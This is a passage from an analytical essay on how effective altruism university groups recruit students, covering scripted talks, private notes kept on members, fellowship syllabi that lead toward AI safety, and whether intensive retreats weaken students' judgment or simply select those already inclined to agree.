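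One commenter saw nothing wrong with a standard talk, and compared it to a national climate group giving its local chapters a presentation to use. The commenter suggested making clear that EA is a global movement and not just a club at one university. This seems right, and one sentence at the start of the talk would be enough. Another commenter replied that the scripts covered small-group discussions as well as talks. Scripted discussions are harder to defend, because people in a small group assume that the others are speaking for themselves.

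Scripts also help beginners. CEA's program for starting new groups asked that at least one organizer have spent 25 hours on EA ideas, roughly what an introductory fellowship takes. A script checked by more experienced people will prevent some of the mistakes that someone with so little background would make in front of strangers.

But a script stops helping when students start asking questions. One commenter worried that the students who can spot a hole in an argument on first hearing are the ones who might make progress on alignment, and that few things would put them off more than a host with no adequate response. Stopping to check what the script says about the objection "might actually be worse". The commenter didn't expect organizers to have perfect answers, but thought they should know the common objections well enough to say where someone has discussed them or which week of the fellowship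 covers them, and should take new objections seriously.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has tried to discourage recitation. In its exercise *For Effective Altruism University Group Tabling*, students who staff a club's table spend five minutes listing talking points and another five turning them into a pitch, with sample pitches to help. CEA wants "accurate pitches not necessarily convincing pitches", and asks students to say something they believe and understand. It also tells them that in many cases their passion will interest other students more than the ideas will. That's probably true of a two-minute chat at a club fair, but it fits badly with the emphasis on accuracy, since a volunteer's excitement is very weak evidence that the claims are right.

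### Notes on students

Record-keeping is also ordinary. Commenters pointed out that fraternities and sororities track who comes to which events, and that student publications track how many articles someone has written. One commenter had run recruitment for a sorority at a college where about half the students belonged to such groups, and had kept a file much like a CRM, called the "Potential New Member Sheet". Another commenter first thought a CRM was basic good practice, then realized that the leaders of their own student group hadn't kept one, as far as they knew, and that it would have been a bit creepy if they had. That commenter ended up in favor because student groups die so easily when their leaders graduate.

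Records can help the students too. An organizer who notes that a student cares about pandemics can later send that student a relevant internship listing.

An EA group's notes differ from a newspaper's tally of articles, which covers what a student did in public. McCurdy advised organizers to make their groups places where people could have "intimate conversations", since choosing a career is a huge decision and it can be hard to talk about your deepest values. Notes on a one-to-one record what a student told someone who seemed to be making friends. The student might have said less if they had known about the file, so organizers should ask before keeping such notes, even if they only ever use them to help.

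Asking people for permission to keep notes on them isn't difficult. The former sorority recruiter, who now worked with a non-EA group that discussed sensitive subjects, would offer to introduce people to others in the chapter with something in common, then ask whether they minded some notes. Another commenter, who was mentoring organizers at the University of Texas, proposed that clubs keep their CRMs openly. Organizers would ask members which causes and opportunities interested them, explain why the club was keeping the answers, and delete them whenever a member asked.

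The Texas proposal would fix most of the problem with almost no effort. But it deals mainly with what members choose to tell the club, and a student would most want to know whether an organizer considers them "promising." A club could let students read their own entries, which would probably make organizers write fairer ones.

How many clubs kept notes without asking is unknown. Hawking had clearly come across the practice, but nobody in the discussion had counted.

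Hawking's general rule was that organizers shouldn't do anything many people would find creepy if they learned of it. Since organizers may have lost their sense of what seems creepy, Hawking suggested asking a handful of friends outside EA before trying anything new. This works well for secret notes, and for the organizer who would use any tactic that worked. It's less reliable for scripts, because people differ so much in what creeps them out, and a sorority member and a mathematician may give opposite answers. The test also catches only things that organizers hide. Hawking's friend watched the organizers pass over his objection in front of the whole group, which was bad teaching but not something anybody would call creepy.

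### Objections that nobody answers

A facilitator can sometimes move on from an objection without dodging it. Philosophers haven't settled what we owe to people who may never exist, and five undergraduates won't settle it in one evening. The facilitator can say that the group will assume the claim for now and return to the disagreement when a later argument depends on it. Economics courses often do this, but Hawking's friend never got the later discussion.

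In a reply to Hawking's post, James from GCP agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice to organizers and thought many of them would too, but doubted that they were trying very hard to maximize a metric. To James, most student groups seemed small, somewhat chaotic and "not very good at optimising for anything in particular". Their leaders had a few hours a week and a lot of coursework, so they talked to the students who already agreed and didn't have the time or patience to argue with the others.

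This is probably a better explanation of the friend's experience than a plan to manipulate him. But it's a weaker defense than it sounds, because the doubters are neglected either way. James thought the diagnosis, if right, was a reason to give student groups more resources, so that organizers would have time for people who disagreed. That could work, but only if organizers spend the extra time on doubters rather than on the keenest students.

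CEA knew about the problem. Besides warning new organizers not to evangelize, McCurdy told them that their role was "to empower and enable talent", and that they should see themselves as fellow explorers, not teachers. They should present the group as an opportunity to improve the world, without guilt trips. McCurdy credited much of the wording to a presentation by GCP, so GCP, which handed out a ready-made talk, was also telling organizers not to be salesy. The talk and the advice are compatible, but a new organizer would find the talk much easier to follow.

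In a talk at an EA conference in early 2023, McCurdy used invented characters to show how the advice gets lost. Skeptical Serena asks whether anyone can predict the long-run consequences of our actions, and whether randomized trials are useless if nobody can. Zealous Zack replies that even 20-year studies show that the programs work. Serena points out that no study can measure all the effects, but Zack is already talking to someone else. His answer is sensible enough, but it addresses a slightly easier question than hers, and she leaves thinking that nobody listened.

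Calling the organizer a fellow explorer doesn't remove the imbalance either, because the organizer chose the readings and has heard most of the objections before. Hawking advised organizers to assume that people find them more authoritative and harder to criticize than they realize, and to seek criticism out or reward it in front of other potential critics. One commenter, who said they had led Bible study groups "badly", recalled that leaders there encouraged discussion but never really approved of it. They suggested using two leaders, one to argue for EA and one to moderate and cut the advocate off when needed. This is a good idea, but it is much easier for a club with plenty of facilitators.

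Some people thought organizers should argue more. A commenter on McCurdy's post had a "very limited" impression that organizers were too humble. A newcomer who asks "what about X?" often wants to know the EA view of X, and there is often a clear answer. When someone asks about the environment, telling them that EA respects many values and that their cause is super important is polite but less honest than giving them the answer. McCurdy's talk also illustrated this with a character, Overly Open Otis, who agrees to spend the group's time on a problem because it affected a member personally.

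Another commenter on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* defended open persuasion. A speaker who says "I want to persuade you" and then gives an argument is being straightforward, while one who insists that nobody needs to change their mind seems not to take their own beliefs seriously. On this view, the organizers who thanked Hawking's friend failed because they weren't persuasive enough, and they should have had an answer. Someone else agreed but still disliked it when near-strangers argued about what was good for them, and thought that pressing strong moral views on people at a club fair was what missionaries do.

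The defense of open persuasion is mostly right. You can explain something while trying to convince someone of it, as long as you give them what they need to disagree with you. It matters more that both sides have to give reasons, and Banerjee's account suggests that they often didn't. When Banerjee identified as a longtermist who cared about AI safety at EA events, people approved and didn't ask for evidence. After Banerjee began to have doubts, it was up to Banerjee to explain them.

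Banerjee's remedy was for experienced members to ask newcomers more often why they take AI safety seriously. Banerjee suspected that members usually got excited and went straight to internships, and joked that the question might even talk the newcomer out of it, "God forbid!" Organizers can use the same question to check themselves. An organizer who would rather not ask it, for fear that the student's answer will be weak, has stopped explaining and is trying to keep a recruit.

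McCurdy, by then leading CEA's university groups team, replied that the team was also "quite worried" about epistemic norms in student groups. The team interviewed organizers and raised several counterarguments to see whether they understood the case for their views and the common case against. The most common reason for declining to support a group was roughly that its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. CEA told those organizers to read more and encouraged them to reapply. McCurdy admitted that the team had accepted some people it shouldn't have, and that it sometimes knowingly accepted people who didn't yet understand an important argument, because students are still learning. McCurdy expected that most clubs, whatever their cause, had a lower bar.

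This safeguard goes further than advice, but it tests what organizers know rather than how they run a discussion. An organizer can handle counterarguments well in an interview and still rush past them in a session with 20 minutes left and two readings to cover.

### When the syllabus has a destination

Banerjee's sketch of Columbia's Arete fellowship describes a course that leads students toward one outcome. In week one they learn that they can use their money and time to change the world, and in week two that some charities are far better than others. In week three they are asked to empathize with animals. In week four they are told that the world might end and that they should take this more seriously than anything so far. Week five covers longtermism, and students who find it weird are told to take ideas more seriously. In week six they are told that AI is going to kill everyone and that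 they should be working on it. Week seven is about what the students think, but if they say anything against EA, the facilitator lectures for a few minutes in its defense ("sometimes rightfully so, other times not so much"). In week eight they are told to act by going to a conference, a retreat, and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Banerjee wrote "I'm obviously exaggerating" but thought the sketch was close to the real dynamics, especially when the facilitator was new and excited. The order of topics is about right and similar to Harvard's 2023 syllabus. The tone is Banerjee's own, and the Harvard session that Scott and Wall-Feng watched was much more like an ordinary class.

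Every course has an order and a viewpoint. A teacher starts with what students already accept because the harder material builds on it. For example, an argument about future people is easier to follow after one about people far away. The same order would suit someone who wanted to win agreement in small steps. You can't tell from the syllabus alone whether the order is meant to explain or to persuade.

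In the sketch, students spend three weeks on extinction, longtermism and AI before they discuss their own views in week seven. Students put off by those three weeks may have left by then, so the session meant for doubts may have fewer doubters in it. If the facilitator also spends that session defending EA, a student's objection can't change anything at any point in the course. A club could fix this by assigning a serious critic in each of the contentious weeks, without changing the order of causes. Banerjee proposed that groups run writing fellowships, in which members would work out their own cause prioritization.

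CEA did want some principles fixed. McCurdy told organizers not to water down impartiality (counting everyone's interests equally) or cause neutrality (choosing a cause by how much good you can do) to keep people who disagreed with those principles. That's reasonable, because a group that gave them up would no longer be teaching EA. But a group isn't practicing cause neutrality if it has already settled on the cause. It can openly teach its method and defend it strongly, but it still owes students a real chance to reach a different answer from the organizer's.

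The organizer who would "kind of want to" play the right moves had already decided what students should conclude. This is only one remark about a hypothetical, and many people who believe a problem could kill everyone would feel the same temptation. The problem is that the organizer would have no reason to prefer a good argument to a flattering invitation if both worked equally well. One commenter thought organizers could avoid working against students in this way by offering to help them pursue their own values and keep other careers open.

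James gave similar advice: "It's not your job to make someone an EA". James thought organizers should give students the chance to hear the ideas and accept that some won't agree, and wrote that "a hurried EA aims to persuade". The advice came from experience, as James described having once argued with people fervently and badly.

GCP, though, wanted its own materials to defend its "urgent longtermist view" (roughly, that threats to the long-run future need work now). James explained this in another forum exchange, while offering to pay people for answers to common questions about EA. A good answer would acknowledge that people in EA disagree, but it would do more than survey their opinions. James thought the result would probably be a bad FAQ for EA's main website, apologized for the confusion and clarified the request. An organization with a position is entitled to publish its case for it,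 and James was open about doing so. It would be a problem if an EA group presented those answers as EA's.

### Objections in an AI safety fellowship

Students who join AISST's introductory fellowship at Harvard can tell from the club's name that it will cover AI safety rather than other causes such as malaria, but not whether they'll hear the case that the danger from AI is overstated.

AISST's description of the spring 2025 program lists interpretability, learning from human feedback, goal misgeneralization and eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people can't check). Participants needed to know basic machine learning and often read research papers on specific parts of the alignment problem. The description doesn't mention any time for objections to the case for AI risk, so applicants can't tell whether objections get a full session, ten minutes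 here and there, or no time at all.

Fellowship discussions naturally include some criticism of research methods. Researchers often argue about whether a method works, and a student who thinks an interpretability result is weak can say so to a facilitator with research experience, who should be able to answer properly. But a student can spend a whole evening on whether a method works without asking how likely a catastrophe is, or whether preventing one is a good reason to change careers. Clubs could easily tell applicants which week covers those questions and which critics they'll read.

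## What do retreats do to students' judgment?

On a retreat, students eat dinner with the people making the arguments, talk to them until late and sleep down the hall from them. This makes it harder to try a doubtful argument on someone outside the group, such as a roommate, as a student could after a weekly meeting. Organizers who liked retreats thought this was why they worked, while critics thought it led students to come home believing things they hadn't checked.

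### The case for a weekend away

Trevor Levin, the Harvard organizer, argued in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (2022) that retreats should be a top priority for student groups, and maybe the top one. Levin kept hearing the same story in one-to-ones at EA conferences. Someone had more or less accepted EA's arguments about which problems mattered but carried on with other work, until they went on a retreat and thought, "I actually should change my life about this."

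Levin's explanation was that career decisions among high-achieving students are "primarily identity-driven". A student who has always planned to be a surgeon can accept every step of an argument for working on pandemics and still not consider doing it, because that would mean giving up part of her identity. Levin had identified as a "public policy generalist" and needed to feel safe letting go of that. Classrooms don't help much, since students are used to discussing ideas there without acting on them. Levin thought a change that might otherwise take months or years could happen in a day or two on a retreat.

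Levin's advice on running a retreat followed from this. Fewer than half of the attendees should be newcomers, meaning people who haven't finished an introductory syllabus or read a lot on their own. (The range in the engagement growth model was 10 to 30 percent.) Everyone should stay at least one night and preferably two, ideally early in the fall semester, when students are most open to new activities. The schedule should leave plenty of time for one-to-ones, walks, and something like a Hamming circle, where a small group helps each member think through their biggest problem. Time to reflect alone is on a second list, of things Levin felt less sure about, and neither list includes time to read.

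When a commenter asked how many people changed their plans, Levin guessed, "not with much confidence", that the typical attendee gets slightly more into EA and that 5 to 10 percent make a major shift, such as going from seeing EA as a cool way to think about climate policy to "holy shit, x-risk" (existential risk). The Harvard group's spring retreat had about 32 attendees and took 10 to 12 hours to organize. At that rate, two or three attendees would make a major shift, for roughly three to eight hours of preparation each. A facilitator puts at least that much time into one weekly section, so the organizers' excitement is understandable.

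But the guess counts shifts whether or not they were good. Levin's stories also came from people at EA conferences, where you're unlikely to meet anyone who changed plans on a retreat and later regretted it.

The same commenter wondered whether walks on a scenic part of campus would provide most of the benefit. Levin thought they wouldn't, because walks lack the "sustained interaction in a self-contained social world" that a retreat offers. Banerjee later objected to much the same feature of retreats.

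### Eight weeks in four days

An organizer at Tufts University took Levin's idea further and tried to fit an introductory fellowship into four days at a rented house in Maine. Eight students came, five of them on the introductory track, along with four organizers and four professionals. On the second day, the introductory students covered cognitive biases, global health, ethics, animal welfare, existential risk, longtermism and AI risk, with no assigned reading beforehand. The third day included a session on criticisms of the movement. In another exercise, students who disagreed about the biggest existential risk met in small groups to find out why. They spent about half their waking hours cooking, walking, playing games and talking.

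The organizer called the effect "manic retreat magic" and planned the program to peak on the last night, when people are usually "most open to new ideas" and probably also most tired.

The retreat's feedback scores were similar to those from ordinary fellowships, which surprised the organizer, who had never felt so close to a group of new students. More of the retreat students stayed involved afterwards, but this may be because the organizer had personally invited people who seemed thoughtful and excited about EA. The retreat cost about $9,000 for eight students, or $1,125 each, while a fellowship for 12 to 14 students cost about $1,800, or roughly $140 each. The organizer remained unsure which format was better.

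The organizer listed speed as one advantage, since taking four days instead of eight weeks adds 52 days to a student's more useful career. At the 20 percent discount rate that CEA used to value careers, starting 52 days sooner makes a career worth only about 2.6 percent more. If learning everything in one weekend makes students even slightly worse at choosing what to work on, the harm could easily outweigh that gain.

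Retreats are also much harder to leave. A student who decides in week two of a fellowship that EA isn't for them can stop coming. The Tufts organizer noted that a student who decides this on a retreat is "basically forced to stick around and have a bad time", which makes things worse for everyone else. The organizer's answer was to invite people who already knew what they were getting into. This is fair to the students, but it means those who attend have fewer doubters to talk to.

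### How Banerjee was convinced

Banerjee went from newcomer to AI safety advocate in a few months. After Columbia's spring fellowship, Banerjee asked the organizers how to get more involved, and they suggested EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for people building longtermist communities. Banerjee got into both and attended them three months after first getting involved. Banerjee enjoyed the conference but felt lost at the retreat among people confidently discussing strange ideas, and mostly nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense."

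After each conversation, Banerjee knew not to change their mind too much. But almost everyone said that AI safety was the most important cause, and by the end Banerjee "couldn't help but be convinced". Banerjee became president of the Columbia group soon after getting home, and felt duped only after several months and a second look at critics including Hawking.

Banerjee thought that retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", and described how. You are in an unfamiliar place and a little uncomfortable, so you are less willing to stand out by disagreeing with the organizers. People make confident claims about subjects you know little about. You have little time to read the counterarguments in your room, and you are there to meet people, so you end up trusting the others, who are clearly smart. Agreeing also wins you approval. If you check the claims once you're home, you already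 believe them strongly, so it is harder to change your mind.

Banerjee knew to be careful after each conversation and was convinced anyway. Suppose you start out 10 percent confident that AI safety is the most important problem, and each person who tells you so is reason to multiply the odds by 1.2. One conversation takes you to about 12 percent, which seems cautious. Twenty take you to about 81 percent. That would be right if all 20 people had worked it out independently. If they had all relied on the same three sources, and you counted each source once, you should end up at about 16 percent. Being cautious about each conversation doesn't help unless you also ask where everyone got their opinion. At a retreat for longtermist organizers, many people would agree simply because of who was invited.

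Banerjee later ran a retreat where every participant was new to EA, which broke Levin's rule about newcomers, and counted it as a failure because it convinced nobody. The retreat that had converted Banerjee was full of committed people, so both results match what Levin would have predicted. Two retreats with different people and programs can't prove much, but if the arguments were the main reason people were convinced, you'd expect them to have convinced at least someone at the second retreat.

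Many of these conditions also exist outside EA. Academic summer schools, for example, put students in an unfamiliar place with confident experts and no time to check what they hear. But summer schools don't usually ask students to reconsider their careers by the end of a weekend, and their lecturers often disagree with one another in front of students.

Levin and Banerjee mainly disagreed about why students who hear an argument and can't refute it carry on as before. Levin attributed this to inertia, which a retreat could help students overcome. Banerjee quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that for nearly everyone, nearly all the time, "taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy", because people who can't yet tell good arguments from bad ones will act on some terrible ones. On that view, inertia protects students. Both can be right about different people. A student who has spent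 a year reading about AI risk and can't face changing majors might need a weekend away, while one who heard of it last month needs to read more. Levin's cap on newcomers pushes retreats toward the first kind of student, but it also means the newcomers who do attend are surrounded by people who have already made up their minds.

Banerjee eventually changed their mind back, which counts against the idea that a retreat does permanent damage. But before then, Banerjee had taken over a student group and encouraged the two fellows who picked AI safety. Someone who runs a student group can affect many people through a belief they hold for only a few months.

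### What the defenders conceded

McCurdy apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's summits, and called retreats "high-variance interventions". McCurdy accepted that organizers could do more to make retreats humble and welcoming, but rejected the idea that they work mainly by disabling people's defenses. McCurdy argued that students rarely get time to think about big ideas, and that meeting people who work on these problems shows them that they could too. McCurdy's own first retreats were intense, and McCurdy often felt out of place at them but still considered them hugely valuable.

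McCurdy also thought it helped to return to a community that would challenge the ideas, and strongly supported other people having one. Such a community is a good safeguard and addresses Banerjee's complaint about having no one to check with, but it can help only once the student gets home. It is also less useful for first-year students, who may not have many close friends at college yet, and for anyone whose closest friends are in the same club.

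Levin withdrew the endorsement of retreats in August 2023, partly because Levin saw merit in Banerjee's criticism and partly because of what Levin believed had made HAIST successful. Levin now thought student groups should mostly help people learn a lot and get very good at things the world needs, by giving them a welcoming place on campus to work and talk. Retreats were also more costly than Levin had realized. Levin thought organizers who still wanted to run one should have a particular audience and purpose, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to people who work on it in Washington, rather than general bonding.

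Levin still thought groups should consider such events, depending on their needs and capacity, but preferred to call them workshops because the ones Levin had run had so much content. Changing the name doesn't affect how much students sleep or who else is in the room, but having a specific purpose does help. A student who goes to Washington to learn what policy staff do can decide against the job without anyone needing to consider the trip a failure, because the student still learned what the work involves.

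A commenter on Banerjee's post had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning techniques. CFAR deliberately used the same kind of intensity to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter knew this was risky, and admired CFAR for using it only to teach people to think better, not to convince them of any conclusion. Many staff were certain that preventing human extinction was necessary, but the commenter never heard them discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety. The commenter had also come to prioritize AI safety, but became much less keen on continuing the university programs in their current form after learning that student retreats used a similar atmosphere to push a cause.

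This suggests a sensible rule that organizers who make people unusually open to new ideas shouldn't use the occasion to recommend their own. The Tufts retreat would have broken it, because the introductory students learned about cognitive biases and the danger from AI on the same day. But following the rule doesn't guarantee neutrality, since staff who all believe the same thing can pass it on over dinner without putting it on the schedule. And in a house full of people worried about AI, telling students to "take ideas seriously" works a lot like telling them to worry too, even though it sounds like advice about how to think.

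### What attendees reported

Levin and Jeyapragasan organized two retreats for HAIST and MAIA in the fall of 2022, and 85 different people attended at least one. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* calls the retreats "unusually impactful (even compared to other retreats)" because multiple participants at each said they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment or related fields. It doesn't report how many participants said this, or how likely they had been to pursue those careers before.

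The guests came from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety lab) and Open Philanthropy. In Banerjee's account, the reward for agreeing was approval. At these retreats, a student who seemed committed might also impress a future employer or funder, which is a reason to discount what students said over the weekend. But the retreats came at the end of the semester and drew many of the most engaged fellows, who had already spent weeks on the readings and so were much better placed to judge what they heard than Banerjee had been in San Francisco.

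The broadest evidence comes from CEA, which gives a third of its main fund for EA groups to retreats. During an internship there, Farestvedt (2024) reviewed 15 of these retreats in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*. The review drew on budgets, attendee surveys and 15 interviews, 11 with organizers and only four with ordinary attendees. Each retreat had its own survey, which attendees usually filled out on the last day. The median university retreat had 15 attendees and received $2,061 from CEA.

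Attendees most often valued the deeper connections they made. They also often said they had learned something or now took some causes more seriously. Seven of 16 attendees applied for a call with 80,000 Hours because of retreats in New Zealand and the American Midwest. One Midwest retreat led to a new AI safety group, and one in Hungary probably helped an attendee find an employer in the field.

Farestvedt thought the friendships might matter most, reasoning that a retreat turns acquaintances into friends, friends feel at home in the group, and people who feel at home stay and eventually do more good. As with the engagement growth model, friendship would keep students in the group about as well if the group were wrong, and a student whose friends are all in the group has more to lose by disagreeing with it. Banerjee called it a bad sign when people feel they will risk a friendship if they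 stop seeming impactful. The review was about getting more value per dollar, so it had no question for attendees about whether they had felt free to disagree.

Another retreat in the Midwest, in April 2022, surveyed its student participants before and after. Thirty answered the first survey and 15 the second, after a COVID case ended the weekend early. The average number of people in EA whom they felt comfortable asking for a favor rose from 6.4 to 12.5. Their reported chances of pursuing a high-impact career barely moved. Eight of the 21 who answered that question before the retreat put their chances above 80 percent, as did three of the seven who answered it afterwards. With so few replies, a couple of major shifts in either direction could have been missed, but the result fits CEA's finding that retreats mostly bring people closer together. When asked about their concerns, two participants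 mentioned dogmatism or a cult mentality, and one was worried about "not having many concerns with EA".

### Who gets invited, and who argues

Organizers who were disappointed in a retreat often decided they should have been pickier. Akash Wasil helped run an early two-day retreat for promising students who had just finished fellowships at Penn and three nearby colleges. In *We Ran a “Next Steps” Retreat for Intro Fellows*, he guessed that 40 to 50 percent of the students had been highly engaged and "taking things seriously", and he wanted 80 or 90 percent.

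The same thing happened in April 2026 at a retreat in California for 50 students and 13 guests. In *We ran the first West Coast EA Retreat (a retrospective)*, AK, Alex and colleagues regretted letting in students who knew little about EA, because even one such student could make talks and one-to-ones worse for everyone else. They suggested interviewing each applicant several times. They also worried that people who commuted instead of staying overnight would miss the late-night conversations where much of the bonding happens.

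Organizers' selection criteria matter a great deal. Asking students to do the reading first would protect them, because they'd arrive knowing some of the objections. Selecting students who are "taking things seriously" could easily exclude someone who has read everything and isn't convinced.

At the California retreat, guests held two formal debates, one of them on prioritizing AI safety in community building. Students voted for a winner and wrote down which ideas had persuaded them. This format should help doubters, because someone is assigned to disagree and a nervous newcomer doesn't have to go first. But the students also sat through seven hours of lectures with one half-hour break, and many slept badly. AK and colleagues recommended more breaks, more beds and fewer lectures next time. *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026* describes a simpler approach at a smaller retreat that June,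 where the program for nine people included a session on "red teaming EA", which means deliberately looking for its weaknesses.

Satisfaction scores can't show whether any of this improves students' judgment. *Lessons from the Fifth Midwest Retreat* (Foerster, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reported that 36 attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the retreat at 9.44 on average and had an average of 5.54 useful one-to-ones each. Those are excellent results, but people who had simply been swayed by the group would probably have given high scores too.

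### A diary from the 2026 workshop

The most detailed account of a recent event is *Are we cooked?*, by a Carnegie Mellon student who attended the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups' workshop in late March 2026. The student recorded their views during the flight there, after each day and on the way home. Before arriving, the student was "very anti-company" and thought that companies mostly used the AI race with China to escape regulation, that the world wouldn't end in five years, and that nobody should drop out of college over AI.

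The first evening included a talk by someone from Anthropic, who had the audience estimate the chance of AI killing more than a billion people under various scenarios. That night the student wrote that maybe working at OpenAI "isn't inherently wrong", given good intentions. On the second day, the student spent almost every minute from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. thinking and talking to people, and by the third day had a cold. Many of the speakers thought AI might automate research within two or three years. Only one of the second day's speakers was an academic, and the student, who wanted to become one, began to wonder whether an academic career would have enough impact.

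The conditions are close to those Banerjee described, but the student kept arguing. On the third day the student argued with people about AI's effects, and on the bus home about academia and how soon very powerful AI would arrive. On the delayed flight back, the student accepted that there were real reasons to think AI might soon automate all research. The student still wanted strong regulation, planned on graduate school and thought the field paid too little attention to less extreme outcomes. The student also felt oddly alone for a couple of days, and learned that other people who go to these workshops do too.

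This is good evidence that a student can come out of such a weekend with their own opinions, but weaker evidence that most do, since someone who writes down their views beforehand and calls themselves "naturally stubborn" is probably harder to sway than average. It also doesn't show why the student softened on OpenAI. The student had met thoughtful people who worked at AI companies and were worried about AI, which is relevant evidence about those companies, but had also spent a long evening being friendly with them. Either would have led to the same diary entry, and the student probably couldn't have said how much each contributed.

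### Asking again months later

On the last day of a retreat, a student who has thought hard and one who has been swept up in the group's enthusiasm may give the same survey answers. Following up later should help distinguish them, because enthusiasm that depends on being with the group ought to fade once the retreat ends. A commenter on *We Ran a "Next Steps" Retreat for Intro Fellows* asked whether the organizers had followed up with attendees, but the only reply was about a broken link to one of the social activities.

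In *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective*, Wache (2023), an organizer, reports a survey of participants four months after the retreat. It received 36 replies, a response rate of about 54 percent. Seven people said the retreat had influenced which area they chose to work on. One had quit a job to move into AI safety, and another had decided to stay with a topic instead of switching. Those seven are about 10 percent of all participants. If the people who didn't reply were influenced at the same rate as those who did, the share would be 19 percent. On the last day of the retreat, nine people had said they would start a project because of it. Wache expected perhaps five people to start one, but more than nine participants did.

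So the effects of a retreat can last. But everyone at this one already worked on AI safety or intended to, and about half had jobs. They could judge what they heard far better than a sophomore who had just finished a fellowship. A lasting effect doesn't prove good judgment either, because a student who comes home, joins the club's core group and spends every evening with people from the retreat may keep a belief for years without examining it.

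People's accounts of how an event affected them are also unreliable. In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) instead asked attendees of an Australian EA conference about their recent behavior and attitudes, once before the event and again six months later, and compared them with people who had some involvement in EA but didn't attend. They found no effect. But with around 40 people in each group, the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting a small average change, and it would easily miss a few people whose lives had changed completely.

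Retreats would need a larger but still feasible study. Suppose 7.5 percent of attendees, the middle of Levin's range, make a major shift, compared with 2 percent of similar students who stay on campus. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 230 people in each group. At 15 people per retreat, the attendees would fill about 15 retreats, as many as Farestvedt reviewed. The comparison group could be students who lost a lottery for places.

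That would show whether retreats change students' plans, but not whether the students had good reasons for changing them. To find that out, organizers could have everyone write down their views and reasons before arriving, as the Carnegie Mellon student did. Six months later, they could ask the same questions again and also ask for the best objection each student knows of. If students had mostly been reflecting, some should have moved away from the group's favored causes, and those who moved toward them should be able to explain what would change their minds. Organizers could also survey students' friends, as CFAR once did with two friends of each workshop participant, before the workshop and about a year later.

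Farestvedt recommended ending retreats with concrete next steps, such as a session where everyone applies for career advice. An even easier test would be to hold that session on campus three weeks later, although applying for a conversation is only a small commitment. Some students would no longer want to apply, and the organizers could ask them why.

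## Were students persuaded, or already inclined to agree?

By the time Banerjee stepped down at Columbia, nearly every highly engaged EA Banerjee knew had decided that AI safety was the most pressing problem, whether or not they had a background in AI. Most of the exceptions were people already committed to animal welfare, who stayed with it, and people with a strong background in biology, who went into biosecurity. Two fellows in Banerjee's section also picked AI safety despite having no background in it.

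These are one person's acquaintances, but a much larger survey of the movement found a similar pattern. In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities found that more involved groups of respondents tended to favor longtermist causes more, and global poverty and climate change less. It warned readers not to infer too strong a relationship.

### Three explanations

Social pressure could have changed students' minds, as Banerjee thought it did on retreats. Or students who leaned toward AI safety from the start could have stayed while the others left. It's also possible that the arguments are good, and that students who thought about them carefully tended to agree.

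If students who favor AI safety are more likely to stay involved, their share of the group can rise sharply without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 students start an EA fellowship and 20 of them already lean toward AI safety. If 60 percent of those 20 stay involved afterwards, and 10 percent of the other 80 do, the group keeps 12 people who favor AI safety and 8 who don't. If people stay at the same rates after an advanced program, about seven who favor AI safety remain, and about one who doesn't. The share who favor AI safety has gone from 20 percent to 60 percent to 90 percent.

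The explanations predict different things:

| | Social pressure | Selection | Good arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each student's view during the program | Moves toward the facilitator's | Hardly moves | Moves toward AI safety, whoever facilitates |
| Students who quit | Often disagreed but didn't say so | Already preferred other causes when they applied | Mostly quit for unrelated reasons |
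| Students who do the readings alone | Change less than those in a group | Hardly change | Change about as much as those in a group |
| Grasp of the best objections | Poor | About the same as before | Better than before |
| After months away from the group | Drift back | Stay put | Stay put unless they learn something new |

All three can be true of the same student. Someone who likes strange arguments may stay in the fellowship for that reason, hear a good argument, and believe it too strongly because everyone else at dinner believes it.

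Banerjee suspected that poor reasoning often played a central part, but acknowledged probably overestimating how much facilitators influence students. Banerjee thought people mostly become highly engaged because "they already had worldviews that mapped closely to EA". In *Redesigning the Intro Fellowship*, a University of Florida organizer similarly doubted that some students would ever act on EA's principles, no matter "if it is me in front of the classroom or Will MacAskill himself".

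If they're right, the harm falls mainly on the students who leave. Banerjee worried that people who liked the weeks on charity and animals but not the ones on AI would wrongly conclude that EA had no place for them. Nobody would have talked the students who stayed into anything, though they too would lose out by having fewer people to disagree with.

Selection is probably even stronger in AI safety programs, where applicants know the subject in advance. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 90 percent of the students in one summer course had already had some contact with EA or AI safety, and 66 percent had read a book on AI safety. Organizers also select students themselves. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that their club placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles that year, and they advise other clubs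 to identify potential talent during the fellowship and invest heavily in it. This is a sensible way to help people into jobs, but a club that follows it can't tell from its placements how many careers it changed and how many promising people it spotted.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, because some people do switch, as Banerjee did for a while. In the 2019 survey, AI was the most common destination for people who had moved away from prioritizing global poverty or animal welfare, as a reply under *EA Survey 2019 Series* confirmed. But the survey can't show how much switching contributed to the movement's changing mix of causes. *EA Survey 2019 Series* notes that you have to follow the same people over time to distinguish veterans changing their views from new members arriving with different ones.

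The commenter under Banerjee's post who appears to be MacAskill wrote that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center for research on how to do the most good, were "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. If the arguments for that risk could convince nearly any careful person, more of those researchers should have agreed with them. But this was in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. A person can also think catastrophe unlikely and still make preventing it their top priority, because so much would be at stake.

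The exceptions Banerjee noticed also don't settle whether students were persuaded or already inclined to agree. A biologist who picks biosecurity may be resisting pressure or just choosing the problem where biology is useful. The second would be good cause prioritization, although Banerjee suspected that some of the exceptions hadn't done much of that either.

### Is an unusual answer a sign of bad reasoning?

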